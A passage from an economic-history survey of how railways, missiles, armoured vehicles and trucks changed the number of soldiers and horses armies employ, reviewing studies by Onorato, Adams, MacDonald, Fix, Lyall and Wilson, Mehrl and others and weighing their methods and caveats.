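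The dates are weak evidence because much else changed around 1859 and 1970. When the researchers used an algorithm to estimate the break dates from British figures for 1728 to 2000, the results were 1914 and 1954. They regard this as broadly consistent with their account. The 1914 date fits, since railways made a war on that scale possible, but 1954 is more than a decade too early for cruise missiles.

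### Kilometres of railway

For a more direct test, Onorato and colleagues used the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles instead of dates. They ran the test first without controls, then with controls for population, income per head, literacy, democracy and a time trend, either common to all countries or separate for each.

| Estimated effect | No controls | Controls, common trend | Controls, separate trends |
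|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km more railway, on army size | +44,000 | +35,000 | +32,000 |
| 10,000 km more railway, on mobilization rate (points) | +0.22 | +0.21 | +0.30 |
| Having cruise missiles, on army size | −427,000 | −3,690,000 | −3,265,000 |
| Having cruise missiles, on mobilization rate (points) | −1.3 | −3.1 | −3.0 |

The railway estimates are stable. A typical difference in network size between cases, 79,000 km, is associated with more than three million extra soldiers. Controlling for railway length shrinks the jump in army size after 1859 from 2.0 million to 0.2 million, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. The 1859 jump in the mobilization rate falls only from 2.1 to 1.2 points and remains statistically significant, so railway length explains less than half of it. Something else that arrived at about the same time must also have mattered, possibly the telegraph or the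 breech-loading rifle, both of which the researchers mention.

Most of the railway network followed commercial demand, and armies made use of it. Onorato and colleagues use Bogart's data on railways between 1860 and 1912 to answer the objection that governments built railways because they wanted big armies, which would make railways a result of military expansion rather than a cause. States under military threat did tend to take over their railways, but states that nationalized them later laid less new track than the others. Private companies owned 93 per cent of the track in Bogart's sample in 1860 and still owned 74 per cent in 1900.

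They also compared the British army with the British navy, which could not use railways to move its forces at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy's manpower grew by a little more than 150 per cent and the army's by 1,231 per cent. Both services belonged to the same state, with the same politics and taxpayers, so most general explanations for a larger military would apply to both. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the railway from that of anything else that favoured armies over navies. Britain was also fighting a different kind of war in 1917 than in 1813, with millions of men holding trenches.

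The railway result holds in a wider sample of 60 countries from 1816 to 2000. Each extra 1,000 km of railway is associated with 7,000 to 11,000 more soldiers, a quarter to a third of the great-power figure. The result mostly holds when both world wars are excluded. It also holds after controlling for the mobilization of neighbouring great powers, though the estimates are somewhat smaller.

Larger railway networks were also associated with universal conscription, meaning a draft that the rich could not buy their way out of. An extra 10,000 km of railway raised the likelihood of universal conscription by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Conscription that let the wealthy escape was much older than the railway and showed no such association. Austria adopted universal conscription in 1868, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874. We cannot tell from the evidence on army size what ordinary people gained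 in return for their service.

### Why the missile result is weaker

Onorato and colleagues say that their results for cruise missiles come with more caveats than those for railways. Without controls, the estimated drop of 427,000 soldiers is not statistically significant. With controls, the estimated drop is 3.7 million, which exceeds the average wartime army of the twentieth century. Because the estimate changes so much when the researchers add a few variables, it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

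The effect disappears when the world wars are excluded, and countries with missiles then have armies of much the same size as countries without them. Both wars came before missiles, and their enormous armies make later ones look small. Few great-power wars took place after 1970, and none was a struggle for survival between great powers. France, for instance, never faced a war after 1970 that required millions of soldiers, so its small armies provide little evidence about whether millions would have been useful.

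The data also cannot distinguish the effect of precise weapons from that of nuclear weapons. The researchers got similar results when they replaced cruise missiles with the possession of nuclear weapons or the number of warheads, and when they moved the break from 1970 to 1957, the year of the first operational intercontinental missile. A state with a nuclear deterrent might shrink its army because it expects no major invasion, even if its conventional weapons need as many people as ever. Both explanations predict smaller armies, but the nuclear one involves a fall in demand for military force, while the precision one involves machines replacing soldiers. The researchers also found no clear link between missiles and the end of conscription.

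### A thousand years of military employment

Adams (2024), in *The rise and fall of armies*, attributes the same rise and fall to economic growth and gives no special role to railways or missiles. Adams joined old estimates of European army sizes to modern data and found that the share of the population in military service climbed for about nine hundred years, peaked in the early twentieth century and then fell. The old estimates cover only wartime, so Adams scaled them to match the modern series over 1816–1925, when the two overlap, and the level of the medieval figures depends on that scaling.

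For 1816 to 2007 Adams had data on up to 146 countries and could compare military employment with income. The best-fitting curve is a hump. Ignoring a constant for each country, it is

*log(soldiers' share of population) = 1.41 × log(income per head) − 0.082 × (log(income per head))²*

The positive term dominates at low incomes and the negative one at high incomes, so the share of soldiers rises with income and then falls. It peaks where the log of income is 1.41 / (2 × 0.082), or about 8.6, which is roughly $5,400 a head in 1990 prices. With war years only, the coefficients are 6.46 and −0.38 and the peak is at about $4,900. Britain had reached roughly that income on the eve of the First World War, so the world wars may have shaped the hump. Adams checked this using only the years since 1950, when a country with twice the income had a share of soldiers about 8 per cent smaller, or 18 per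 cent smaller in war years. The downward slope therefore does not depend on the world wars.

Adams finds that the share of people under arms grew steadily for centuries, whereas Onorato and colleagues find that it stayed flat from 1600 to 1900. The studies use different early counts, and the seventeenth-century great powers included small states that hired many foreigners, which could hide a rise. However, railway length still predicts army size in the great-power data after controlling for income per head, so economic growth alone seems unlikely to explain the jump in army size.

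### When a soldier becomes expensive

In Adams's model, two countries go to war over part of their joint surplus, and each wins a portion that depends on its share of total military power. Everyone is either a soldier or a worker, and workers produce food, military equipment and the surplus that people enjoy. In the paper's example, each person at first eats 90 per cent of what one worker produces, leaving 10 per cent for everything else. When productivity doubles, food takes 45 per cent and leaves 55 per cent. Armies grow at this stage because producing food no longer takes nearly everyone's work.

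Growth also makes each soldier more expensive. A country that puts a worker in uniform gives up what that worker would have produced, which is *Z*, while a unit of equipment always costs one unit of output. When *Z* doubles, a soldier costs as much as twice as many units of equipment as before. The government gets the most military power for its resources when one more soldier adds *Z* times as much power as one more unit of equipment. In Adams's model this happens when

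*(a / (1 − a)) × (G / N)^(1/e) = Z*

Here *G* is equipment, *N* the number of soldiers, *a* the weight of soldiers in producing military power, and *e* the elasticity of substitution between the two. The condition implies that equipment per soldier, *G / N*, grows in proportion to *Z^e*. Since each soldier costs *Z*, the cost of equipment relative to soldiers is *G / (Z × N)*, which grows in proportion to *Z^(e − 1)*. The table shows the results for one doubling of productivity, and then for four doublings in an army that starts by splitting its resources equally between soldiers and equipment.

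| Elasticity *e* | Equipment per soldier when *Z* doubles | Cost of equipment relative to soldiers when *Z* doubles | Soldiers' share of military cost after four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | × 2.30 | +15% | 36% |
| 1.0 | × 2.00 | no change | 50% |
| 0.6 | × 1.52 | −24% | 75% |
| 0.3 | × 1.23 | −38% | 87% |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | −46% | 92% |

Soldiers become better equipped in every row, so the electronics a modern infantryman carries do not show whether machines complement or replace soldiers. The rows differ in where the money goes, which depends, as with any machine that becomes cheaper, on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

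In the model, the long-run size and equipment of armies depend on whether *e* is above or below 1. Suppose war can transfer 4 per cent of the two countries' surplus. If *e* is above 1, spending on equipment settles at 2 per cent of national income and the proportion of people in uniform falls towards zero. If *e* is below 1, spending on equipment falls towards zero as a share of income and 2 per cent of the population serves indefinitely. With an elasticity close to 1, such as 0.95 or 1.05, armies would approach these outcomes very slowly.

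Adams estimated *e* from the ratio of total military spending per soldier to average income. This ratio has risen in France since the nineteenth century, and across countries it rises with income. In the model, if the ratio rises by 0.15 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income, *e* is 1.15. Adams puts *e* between 1.15 and 1.24. The regression coefficients printed in the paper, 0.11 for all years and 0.18 for war years, would give slightly lower values of 1.11 and 1.18. The uncertainty of the war-year estimate matters more, because the model describes war. Given its standard error, *e* could be anywhere from about 1.03 to 1.33, so the data only just exclude 1.

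Even if the figure of 1.2 is right, this substitution is slow. Once farming employs few people, each doubling of income reduces the proportion of soldiers by about 13 per cent, roughly in line with the post-1950 figures of 8 and 18 per cent. Halving the proportion would take a 32-fold rise in income. Yet the great powers' wartime mobilization rate fell by about half after 1970, though none of them was close to 32 times richer than in the world wars. Growth may explain why the number of soldiers drifts down in rich countries, but such a large and fast fall needs another cause, such as a new kind of weapon or a weaker need for military force.

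The two countries in Adams's baseline model always fight, so the model cannot capture a weaker need for military spending. In an extension, they face each other repeatedly and can punish an aggressor later. Faster growth makes future peace worth more, so both sides can hold spending down. If growth is fast enough or the countries are patient enough, they avoid war altogether.

### The British estimates

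Research on Britain alone points the other way. MacDonald's *Capital-Labour Substitution in UK Armed Forces* (2006) concluded that the elasticity was probably "some small positive number", well below earlier estimates. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Economics of Military Outsourcing* (2010), updates this work with data for 1970 to 2000.

Economists have no good figures for the price or the quantity of Britain's military equipment, so MacDonald used a method that needs neither. If a defence ministry keeps its costs as low as it can, the number of service personnel *N* should depend on the size of the defence effort *M* and on real military pay *w*:

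*log N = constant + log M − e × log w*

If pay rose by 10 per cent while the defence effort stayed the same, an elasticity of 1 would lead the ministry to employ about 9 per cent fewer people and make up the difference with other inputs. The cut would be only 1 per cent if the elasticity were 0.1.

A ministry also raises pay when it is short of volunteers, so high pay and low numbers can occur together for reasons unrelated to equipment. MacDonald therefore estimated the ministry's demand for personnel together with the supply of recruits, which depends on civilian wages, unemployment and the number of teenagers.

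In earlier work, Ridge and Smith estimated an elasticity of about 1 from British data for 1953 to 1987, but they had no series for military pay. A comparison of countries in 1976 gave about 0.6, though MacDonald notes that it may be biased because it estimated only the demand side. *Capital-labour substitution in defence provision* (Smith, Humm and Fontanel, 1987) treated substitution as a practical choice between keeping conscription and building a defence that relied heavily on equipment, which had become very expensive.

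When MacDonald's equation includes actual pay and allows for a break in 1990, the estimated elasticity is about 0.1 both before and after the end of the Cold War, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero in either period. The standard error for the years before 1990 is 0.14, which makes a value above about 0.4 unlikely. The standard error for the change after 1990 is 0.66, so the data are consistent with almost any change. The estimates use 29 annual observations, so in practice the finding is about Britain in the last two decades of the Cold War.

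MacDonald acknowledges weaknesses in the method and calls the results a best guess. The method uses defence spending as a proxy for defence output, which nobody can measure. The formula assumes that the ministry minimizes costs, though MacDonald cites evidence that the British forces employed more people than they needed. A ministry with little incentive to economize would respond weakly to higher pay even if equipment could easily replace people. The formula also assumes that the price of defence changes at the same rate as prices generally. But according to the thesis, the real cost of each new piece of British equipment had been rising by at least 2 per cent a year for two decades. If so, equipment was not getting much cheaper relative to soldiers, and the ministry had less reason to substitute it for them than Adams's model supposes.

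### Why the estimates differ

The simplest explanation is that the two sets of figures cover different time spans. A warship built for a crew of 250 needs about 250 people whatever happens to their pay, and it may serve for thirty years. MacDonald's annual figures mostly capture what a ministry can change with the equipment it already has, while Adams's cover nearly two centuries, in which governments replaced their equipment many times over. Governments can also shift money between services, though this takes longer than a budget year. Smith and colleagues observe that an army uses more labour than the other services, so a state that cuts its infantry and enlarges its air force replaces soldiers with equipment even if no rifleman's job changes. The elasticity could therefore be close to zero from one year to the next and above 1 over generations.

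Pay is another source of disagreement. Adams has no data on military pay and assumes that a soldier costs the country what a worker would have produced. That is reasonable as economics, but military budgets leave out the earnings conscripts lose by serving for low pay. Suppose 1 per cent of a country's people serve, each conscript costs the budget a quarter of the average income, and equipment costs 0.75 per cent of national income. Total military spending is 1 per cent of national income, so Adams's ratio is 1. If the state ends the draft and pays its soldiers the average income, the ratio rises to 1.75 although the army's size and equipment have not changed. If income also quadrupled over the same period and equipment kept the same share of it, the true elasticity would be exactly 1, but Adams's method would give about 1.4.

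Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, which probably explains some of the rise in Adams's ratio. The end of conscription may also affect Ridge and Smith's older British estimate, because the first years of their data come from before the change. But MacDonald's data begin in 1970, when every British soldier was a volunteer and pay had to compete with civilian wages.

One bias works in the opposite direction. Adams's ratio uses total military spending, which includes pay, so it moves less than the relative cost of equipment does. If equipment is half of the total, a coefficient of 0.11 implies an elasticity of about 1.22 instead of 1.11. This bias makes the estimate too small when the true value is above 1, but unlike the bias from conscript pay, it could not produce an estimate above 1 by itself.

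Some of the apparent replacement of soldiers by machines is replacement by civilian contractors, because Adams's counts of soldiers exclude support staff hired through private firms. When an army replaces its cooks and mechanics with a contractor's employees, the number of soldiers falls but the spending remains, which looks in the data like a purchase of equipment. MacDonald reports that the United States had fewer than two contractors for every hundred uniformed personnel at the height of the 1991 Gulf War, but 87 per hundred in Iraq and 163 per hundred in Afghanistan in September 2009.

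MacDonald's tests reject the hypothesis that British demand for military personnel followed the same rule before and after 1990, around the end of the Cold War. A regression that doesn't allow for this change could attribute cuts in forces to rising pay when the real cause was the receding Soviet threat. Adams's post-1950 regressions have no measure of threat either. If *e* is below 1, the shrinking of armies since the world wars would have to come from states wanting less military force, because of nuclear deterrence, longer peace or both.

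The evidence so far is fairly convincing that the elasticity is well below 1 for existing forces. A long-run value above 1 is plausible but unproven. Adams's estimate is so close to 1 that a modest error in measuring spending would reverse its prediction about the distant future.

### What military spending measures

Some critics reject measuring armed force by money altogether. The researcher Blair Fix makes this case in *The Business of War and the Mismeasurement of Military Might* (Economics from the Top Down, May 2026). When armies consisted of soldiers with muskets, people could compare them by counting soldiers. A thousand rifles and two aircraft carriers have no natural total, so economists add them up by price. In Fix's view, prices measure the income of the military and its suppliers and do not by themselves measure what the forces can do.

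Fix's figures for the United States show how much comparisons of military spending depend on the measure used. In nominal dollars, spending in 2025 was ten times its Second World War peak. Adjusted for consumer prices, it was 56 per cent of that peak. Relative to average American income, it was only 19 per cent, so the budget could pay about a fifth as many people at the average income of the time. The same effect drives Adams's model, in which each soldier costs more in a richer country. Fix notes that average income in the United States is about six times that in China, so a given sum could employ about six times as many Chinese citizens as soldiers.

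Fix calculates that an Iranian Shahed drone costs as little as $20,000 and delivers up to 100 pounds of explosive, or about $200 a pound. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million and delivers 1,000 pounds, or $2,000 a pound, and the F-35 fighter costs about $10,000 a pound over its lifetime. Fix attributes much of the gap to contractors' profits and a preference for impressive weapons. But the comparison leaves out accuracy and how many weapons get past defenses. If defenders shot down nine in ten Shaheds and no Tomahawks, the two would cost the same per pound of explosive delivered.

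If Fix is even partly right, the estimates of substitution are less reliable. When suppliers raise the price of unchanged equipment faster than incomes grow, Adams's method counts the extra spending as a shift from soldiers to machines. MacDonald's method similarly counts it as greater defence output. This criticism does not apply to the counts of soldiers or to the railway result based on them, but the number of soldiers is only one of the things that make an army strong.

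Fix proposes energy use as a better measure of military power than spending. He compares the American military's share of world income with its share of world energy consumption, and the ratio of the two has more than doubled in fifty years. Taken literally, the ratio implies that the budget overstates American military power more than sevenfold. Fix applies the idea to the 2026 war with Iran, which he sees as an American defeat. The United States outspent Iran's military more than a hundredfold, but Fix suggests that its advantage in energy may have been as little as four to one. Nobody knows how much energy Iran's forces use, so he assumes that they resemble the Iranian economy as a whole. He calls a literal reading of the ratio speculative.

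Energy is also an awkward measure of the change that matters most here. A laser-guided bomb can destroy a bridge in one flight, while unguided bombs would take many flights and far more fuel. An index of energy use would count this improvement as a loss of military power.

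## Why some states mechanize more than others

Budget figures spanning decades make it hard to separate the effect of the price of soldiers from the effects of everything else that changed. Comparing countries in the same years partly solves this problem, because armies that could buy much the same tanks bought very different numbers of them. *The Army You Have* (Sechser and Saunders, 2010) compares the land forces of states from 1979 to 2001. It measures mechanization as the number of armoured fighting vehicles, such as tanks and armoured troop carriers, per hundred ground soldiers.

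*How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) extended the counts to 2019. Armies differ widely in how mechanized they are. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) studied governments that fought rebels between 1989 and 2016. A government near the 90th percentile had about 4.75 vehicles per hundred soldiers, while others had almost none.

The score is crude. It rises when an army buys vehicles, but also when it discharges soldiers. If the army of 100,000 discharges 20,000 people, its score rises from 2 to 2.5 without any new vehicles. An old troop carrier counts as much as the newest tank. Aircraft, ships and missiles don't count at all, so a country that spends its money on bombers may look barely mechanized. A high score also doesn't show that vehicles replaced soldiers.

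### Threats, wealth and the last war

According to Choulis and colleagues, Sechser and Saunders found that strategic factors mattered most: the threats a country faced, its recent experience of battle, and the example of other armies. The great powers applied the lessons of the First World War to the armies that fought the Second, and during the Cold War their clients in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East copied them. Sechser and Saunders also describe the worldwide trend as partly a spiral, in which one state buys tanks to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and buys tanks too, and the first state has spent more money but is no safer than before.

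A spiral like that makes it harder to interpret mechanization as a response to prices. Suppose two rivals each move from 1 vehicle per hundred soldiers to 3 while prices stay the same. An economist who looked only at their budgets might wrongly infer that soldiers had become more expensive or vehicles cheaper.

Wealth matters as well. Mehrl lists population and income per head among the known drivers of mechanization. Income could raise mechanization in two ways, which are hard to separate by comparing countries. A rich state has more money for tanks, and it also has to pay recruits more because they could earn a good living elsewhere. The extra money would raise mechanization even in an army of unpaid conscripts, while the effect of higher pay is the substitution that the task models describe.

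The kind of war a government expects to fight also affects how much it mechanizes. Saunders and Sechser (2014), in *The new defense budget may change less than you think*, explain that mechanized armies are good at conventional war but less effective against insurgents, because fighting insurgents takes more people and armoured vehicles can get in the way. After accounting for other factors, they found that states that had recently lost or drawn a war against insurgents at home were less mechanized on average than states that had not. States that had failed against insurgents abroad were slightly more mechanized, although they too might have been expected to invest in soldiers.

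Saunders and Sechser's explanation is that a government with insurgents at home may have to fight them again and could fall if it loses, whereas a government that failed abroad can vow never to fight such a war again. When they wrote, the Pentagon was proposing to shrink the US Army after Iraq and Afghanistan to a size that could fight a conventional war but not occupy a country for long. In the task models, an employer keeps people for the tasks that machines can't do, but the Pentagon planned to give up one of those tasks. Saunders and Sechser doubted that the plan would last, since American presidents keep ordering the missions that the army has vowed to avoid.

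Few states fight insurgents abroad, so the part of the finding about them must rest on a small group of countries. The difference it describes is also slight.

### Voters who dislike casualties

Democracies might be expected to mechanize more than dictatorships. Erik Gartzke examined this idea in *Democracy and the Preparation for War* (2001). Voters include soldiers and their families, and they can remove a leader whose war kills too many of them. An elected leader who expects this should buy equipment in peacetime that puts fewer people in danger. If the argument is right, a democracy will have more equipment per soldier than a dictatorship of the same wealth facing the same enemies.

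The evidence that democracy encourages mechanization is thin. Mehrl includes regime type among the known drivers of mechanization, citing Gartzke as well as Sechser and Saunders. But Choulis and colleagues, a team that included Mehrl, cite Sechser and Saunders for the opposite view, that institutions did not drive the process. One difficulty is that democracies are on average richer than dictatorships, so a simple comparison would find them better equipped even if voters' concern about casualties had no effect.

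Voters could also affect mechanization in a way that researchers comparing equally wealthy states would misinterpret. People who dislike casualties tend to dislike conscription too, and may vote to end it. The government must then pay enough to attract volunteers, and may buy more equipment because soldiers have become more expensive. Democracies would then look more mechanized, as Gartzke's argument predicts, but because the defence ministry was responding to its wage bill, not because it gave special weight to soldiers' lives.

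### When the state has to pay for its soldiers

The United States ended its draft in 1973, after years of protest against the Vietnam War. *The investment/labor ratio in the Russian armed forces* (Izyumov and Vahaly, 2001) compares what followed with Russia's experience after its market reforms. It measures military investment relative to military labour, which captures spending on new equipment, whereas Sechser and Saunders count the vehicles an army already has.

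They conclude that hiring soldiers at market wages helped to raise American investment per soldier. In Russia, investment per soldier fell. The Russian military had begun to acquire equipment on terms closer to the market's, which made equipment more expensive relative to soldiers, but it still drafted its soldiers. An invented example, using pay figures from Econlib's example of the hidden tax on draftees, shows how the two changes have opposite effects on investment per soldier.

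| | Yearly cost of a soldier to the budget | Price of an armoured vehicle | Soldiers the state could employ for a year at the price of one vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, old equipment price | $12,000 | $1 million | 83 |
| Volunteers, old equipment price | $20,000 | $1 million | 50 |
| Draft, equipment price doubles | $12,000 | $2 million | 167 |

A ministry in the second row gives up 50 soldiers for a vehicle instead of 83, so it has more reason to buy one. A ministry in the third row has less reason to buy, even though the vehicle is equally useful in battle in every row. A draft thus works like a subsidy to armies that rely on people.

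This is better evidence about prices than a comparison of rich and poor countries, because ending a draft changes what the ministry pays for a soldier without making the country richer. But it compares only two countries, both in unusual times. The American army was shrinking after Vietnam, and if a force falls by a fifth while spending on equipment stays the same, investment per soldier rises by a quarter even without any deliberate substitution. Russia's economy shrank sharply in the 1990s, and a ministry short of cash can postpone buying tanks more easily than feeding soldiers. Izyumov and Vahaly claim only that the change in the price of labour contributed to the American rise, which seems about right. The direction of the changes fits the task models, but the comparison doesn't establish how large the elasticity of substitution is.

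### Tanks and the fear of a coup

Governments may also consider the risk of a coup by their own officers when they buy tanks. Using data on armies and coups around the world from 1979 to 2019, Choulis and colleagues found that more mechanized armies were less likely to attempt a coup. This may seem surprising, because an army strong enough to defend the state can also seize it, and people often associate tanks with coup attempts such as those in Chile in 1973, Turkey in 2016, and Zimbabwe in 2017.

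Choulis and colleagues weigh several explanations of how mechanization might prevent coups. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to keep their officers content and busy with modern equipment. Choulis and colleagues object that officers with new tanks may be happier, but they are also better armed and can't credibly promise to stay loyal. Another explanation is that armoured units require technical training, which may produce professional soldiers with less interest in politics. Choulis and colleagues put most weight on the danger of a failed coup. Plotters can never be sure which units will join them. If some stay loyal and both sides have armour, a failed coup becomes a battle between tank crews of the same army, and officers who foresee this may not start one.

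Another possible explanation for the result is that presidents who fear a coup refuse to buy their generals tanks, which would leave armies in coup-prone countries with few vehicles. Under either explanation, some of the difference between countries has nothing to do with saving labour. A president who buys a hundred tanks to please the officers raises the country's mechanization score, but the army may still need as many infantrymen as before.

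### What soldiers learned on foot

The machines discussed so far were another way to produce the same military force. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) argue that mechanization can also remove something soldiers provided without being ordered to. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. They attribute this decline mainly to the mechanization of armies after the First World War.

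An army without engines marched through villages, bought or took its food there, and relied on local guides and gossip, so its soldiers had daily contact with civilians. A mechanized army needs fuel and spare parts that villages can't supply, so these come from outside by supply line. Its vehicles need space, so it tends to live in large bases away from towns, and its soldiers leave the base in armoured vehicles. As a result, it covers more ground but learns less from the people who live there.

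Soldiers gathered information as a by-product of marching, and they lost it when trucks replaced the march. This loss hardly matters in a conventional war, because enemy soldiers wear uniforms. But insurgents hide among civilians, and the government needs someone to tell it who they are. Without that information, soldiers either leave insurgents alone or punish whole villages for the acts of a few, which may drive undecided people to the other side. Comparisons of the cost of trucks and marching leave out this loss.

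Lyall and Wilson found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose, as were occupying powers and states whose opponents had support from abroad. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, the heavily mechanized 4th Infantry Division and the lighter 101st Airborne, which did more of its patrolling on foot. Because both divisions belonged to the same army and fought in the same war, differences in national wealth, politics or training can't explain much of the contrast. Lyall and Wilson argue that the lighter division learned more from the people around it.

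The two divisions had different jobs, however. The 4th was based around Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, and the 101st around Mosul. Either division might have done worse in Tikrit.

The long historical comparison has a similar problem on a larger scale. No state had a motorized army before the First World War, so over the two centuries mechanization coincided with other changes that could also have made insurgents harder to defeat. Colonial rule lost its legitimacy, insurgents acquired modern rifles and foreign sponsors, and governments became somewhat less willing to massacre villages.

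Insurgents also adapt to the army they expect to face. Those who expect tanks have good reason to avoid open battle and hide among civilians, while those facing a weak army may fight in the open and sometimes lose quickly. Mechanized armies would then face more of the wars that are hardest to win, and lose more of them, even if their vehicles did not make them less effective. States that have failed abroad also tend to mechanize a little more, so some of the link between mechanization and defeat may exist because defeat leads states to mechanize.

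### Later tests of the claim

Smith and Toronto rejected the finding outright in 2010, in a reply subtitled *Why Mechanization Doesn't Explain COIN Outcomes* (COIN is military shorthand for counterinsurgency). Caverley and Sechser came closer to supporting it in 2017, reporting that civil wars last longer when the government's army is more mechanized. But longer wars don't show that mechanized governments lose more often, since tanks may help a government hold out for longer.

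Mehrl tested a step in the argument instead of the final result. If armoured soldiers can't tell insurgents from civilians, they should kill more civilians. But armour also makes a government stronger. Mehrl cites evidence that governments which import heavy weapons kill more rebels, and that the rebels become more likely to give up. Civilians tend to side with whoever looks likely to win, so a stronger government has less need to coerce them, which works against the first effect. Mehrl expects rebels to turn to violence to keep civilians in line as they grow weaker and lose willing supporters. There is no opposing effect for rebels, since they can easily identify government soldiers whatever the soldiers ride in.

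The data cover pairs of one government and one rebel group, year by year, from 1989 to 2016, and count only deliberate killings of civilians. Mehrl compared each pair with itself in other years, which removes the influence of fixed features such as terrain, and accounted for changes that affected the whole world at once, such as the flood of used weapons after the Soviet Union broke up. Moving from no armoured vehicles to the 4.75 per hundred soldiers mentioned earlier was associated with about 80 fewer civilians killed by the government, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish statistically from zero. The same change was associated with 190 more civilians killed by rebels, or 590 more once Mehrl controlled for population, income, regime type and the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, and both of these estimates are statistically significant. Mechanization showed no link with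 the government's accidental killings either.

Mehrl concludes that the loss of information and the gain in strength roughly cancel out for governments. The wide margin of error is also consistent with both effects being small. The rebel result could partly arise because a government may buy armoured vehicles when a rebellion is growing, and a growing rebellion may kill more civilians regardless of what vehicles the government has. Comparing each conflict with itself over time doesn't remove this problem, and there is little change within each conflict to study because armies re-equip slowly. The underlying vehicle counts exist only for odd-numbered years, and Mehrl filled in the years between.

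The wars in Iraq allow a finer comparison, because the American and British armies sent light, motorized and mechanized units there in rotation, so the kind of unit a district received depended partly on whose turn it was. Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, and Jacob Walden used monthly records of how mechanized the battalions in each Iraqi district were between 2004 and 2008. Coalition ground forces initiated 62 per cent of the incidents in which the government side killed or injured civilians. Van Wie and Walden found that mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, and that the difference probably spared hundreds of Iraqis from death or injury.

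Commanders may still have decided where to send the armour. If they sent it to the most violent districts, one would expect the mechanized units to have harmed more civilians, so this choice would probably hide the effect Van Wie and Walden found rather than create it. Van Wie calls the figures suggestive.

The proposed explanation reverses Lyall and Wilson's on one point. Soldiers on foot who come under fire shoot back at once at wherever they think it came from, and may call in artillery or aircraft. A crew behind armour can wait, and its commander can check a target before anyone fires. Its gun is also stabilized and more accurate. The vehicle complements the crew's judgement by giving them time to think, much as a machine in Gans and Goldfarb's model frees a worker to do the remaining tasks better. This depends on the armour protecting the crew. Van Wie notes that the insurgents in Iraq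 lacked modern guided anti-tank missiles, and a crew that expects such missiles has no more time to think than an infantryman.

In a second study, Van Wie and Walden looked at how units fought as well as how they were equipped. They propose that armour is most useful while insurgents are strong and a force has to clear an area under fire. Once the government controls the area, they argue, the remaining insurgents blend into the population and information from civilians becomes decisive, so soldiers should get out of their vehicles. On this account, Lyall and Wilson identified a real loss but attributed it to the equipment itself rather than to its use in the later stage of the war.

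Their main case is an American armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents held most of the city and made close to a hundred attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles to clear the city and repel counter-attacks. As it gained control, it sent out more foot patrols and set up 12 outposts among the residents. Violence declined steadily over its nine months there, and local information helped it find the remaining insurgents. Local tribal leaders also turned against al-Qaeda during those months, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the brigade caused. But the case shows that a heavily mechanized force can do the work that Lyall and Wilson thought it would lose, if its commanders are willing to take soldiers out of the vehicles. Outposts and foot patrols need many soldiers, and a brigade built around tanks has fewer to spare than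 a light brigade of the same size.

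## Case histories of horses, tank crews, small-crew ships and remotely piloted aircraft

Counts of vehicles and soldiers show how the balance between them shifted, but not how individual jobs changed. The records are good enough to follow four jobs closely: hauling by horses, loading a tank's gun, running a small warship and flying an aircraft from the ground. In each, a machine took over a specific task, and the number of people or horses needed afterwards depended mostly on the tasks that remained.

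### How railways and trucks first raised the demand for horses

Horses are the standard example of labour that machines replaced completely. In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used them as a warning to workers, because horses had been indispensable in 1910 and were obsolete by 1960. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* takes the warning seriously, but begins by noting that until about 1900 new transport technology had not reduced the number of horses at work, which seems to count against the warning.

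Railways did destroy some of the horses' jobs. In early 1830, 29 coaches ran every day between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But trains delivered only to stations, so passengers and goods still needed horses for the last few miles. Cheap long-distance transport made horses more valuable for these short trips, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

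Armies had the same bottleneck beyond the railhead, where the track stopped. In the First World War, trucks took over part of the remaining distance. Betteridge-Dyson (2024), in *The Equine Learning Curve*, finds that the British army's use of motor vehicles grew by 2,000 per cent during the war, yet horses and mules remained the main means of moving supplies from each division's dumps to the front. Betteridge-Dyson's *Animals* (2024) reports that the army was feeding 28,742 animals at the start of the war and 895,000 by 1918. The National Archives' *Making horses for war* gives about 25,000 horses before the war and 600,000 by the middle of 1917. On either count, the number of animals grew at least as fast as the use of motor vehicles. Cavalry accounted for little of this growth. The National Army Museum notes that the vast majority of the more than 368,000 horses on the Western Front in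 1917 pulled or carried loads.

Much of the increase followed the growth of the army, but the guns also created work for animals. Britain shipped more than five million tons of ammunition to France during the war, and shellfire turned the ground in front of the guns into a swamp that trucks could not cross. Where wagons also got stuck, soldiers loaded shells onto the animals' backs, four on the horse the driver rode and eight on the one beside it. In 1914 a senior British supply officer had expected little use for pack transport on the Western Front. Between 1916 and 1918 about 114,000 mules passed through the main American ports. For the attack at Messines in 1917, the army laid mule tracks in advance, and some supplies reached captured positions within 20 minutes. Betteridge-Dyson concludes that historians are wrong to set horses against machines, because the army used each to make up for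 the other's weaknesses.

Horses also needed many people to look after them. Few city recruits had ever handled a horse, so the army ran courses in horse care, and in April 1917 it sent 128 cavalry officers to teach it in artillery units. Losses of animals averaged 14 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the Boer War. Better care probably explains part of the improvement, but the two wars were too different to say how much.

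Armies turned to engines sooner where horses were scarce. The American Battle Monuments Commission's *Remembering the American War Horse* describes how the American army in France cut more than 1,000 horses from each division's allotment and planned to cut 2,800 more by motorizing its artillery. The army was still 163,000 animals short when the war ended.

### What finally replaced the horse

The German army still used horses when the next war began. A German General Staff report on the mobilized army of March 1939, reproduced in Panzerworld's *Horses in the German Army*, lists 590,250 horses and 124,308 trucks for 3.7 million men. The ratio of men to horses was close to that of a well-run Napoleonic corps, based on figures in Davie's *The Economics and Logistics of Horse-drawn Armies* (2021).

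| Army | Men per horse |
|---|---|
| Typical lightly equipped corps, Napoleonic period | 7 |
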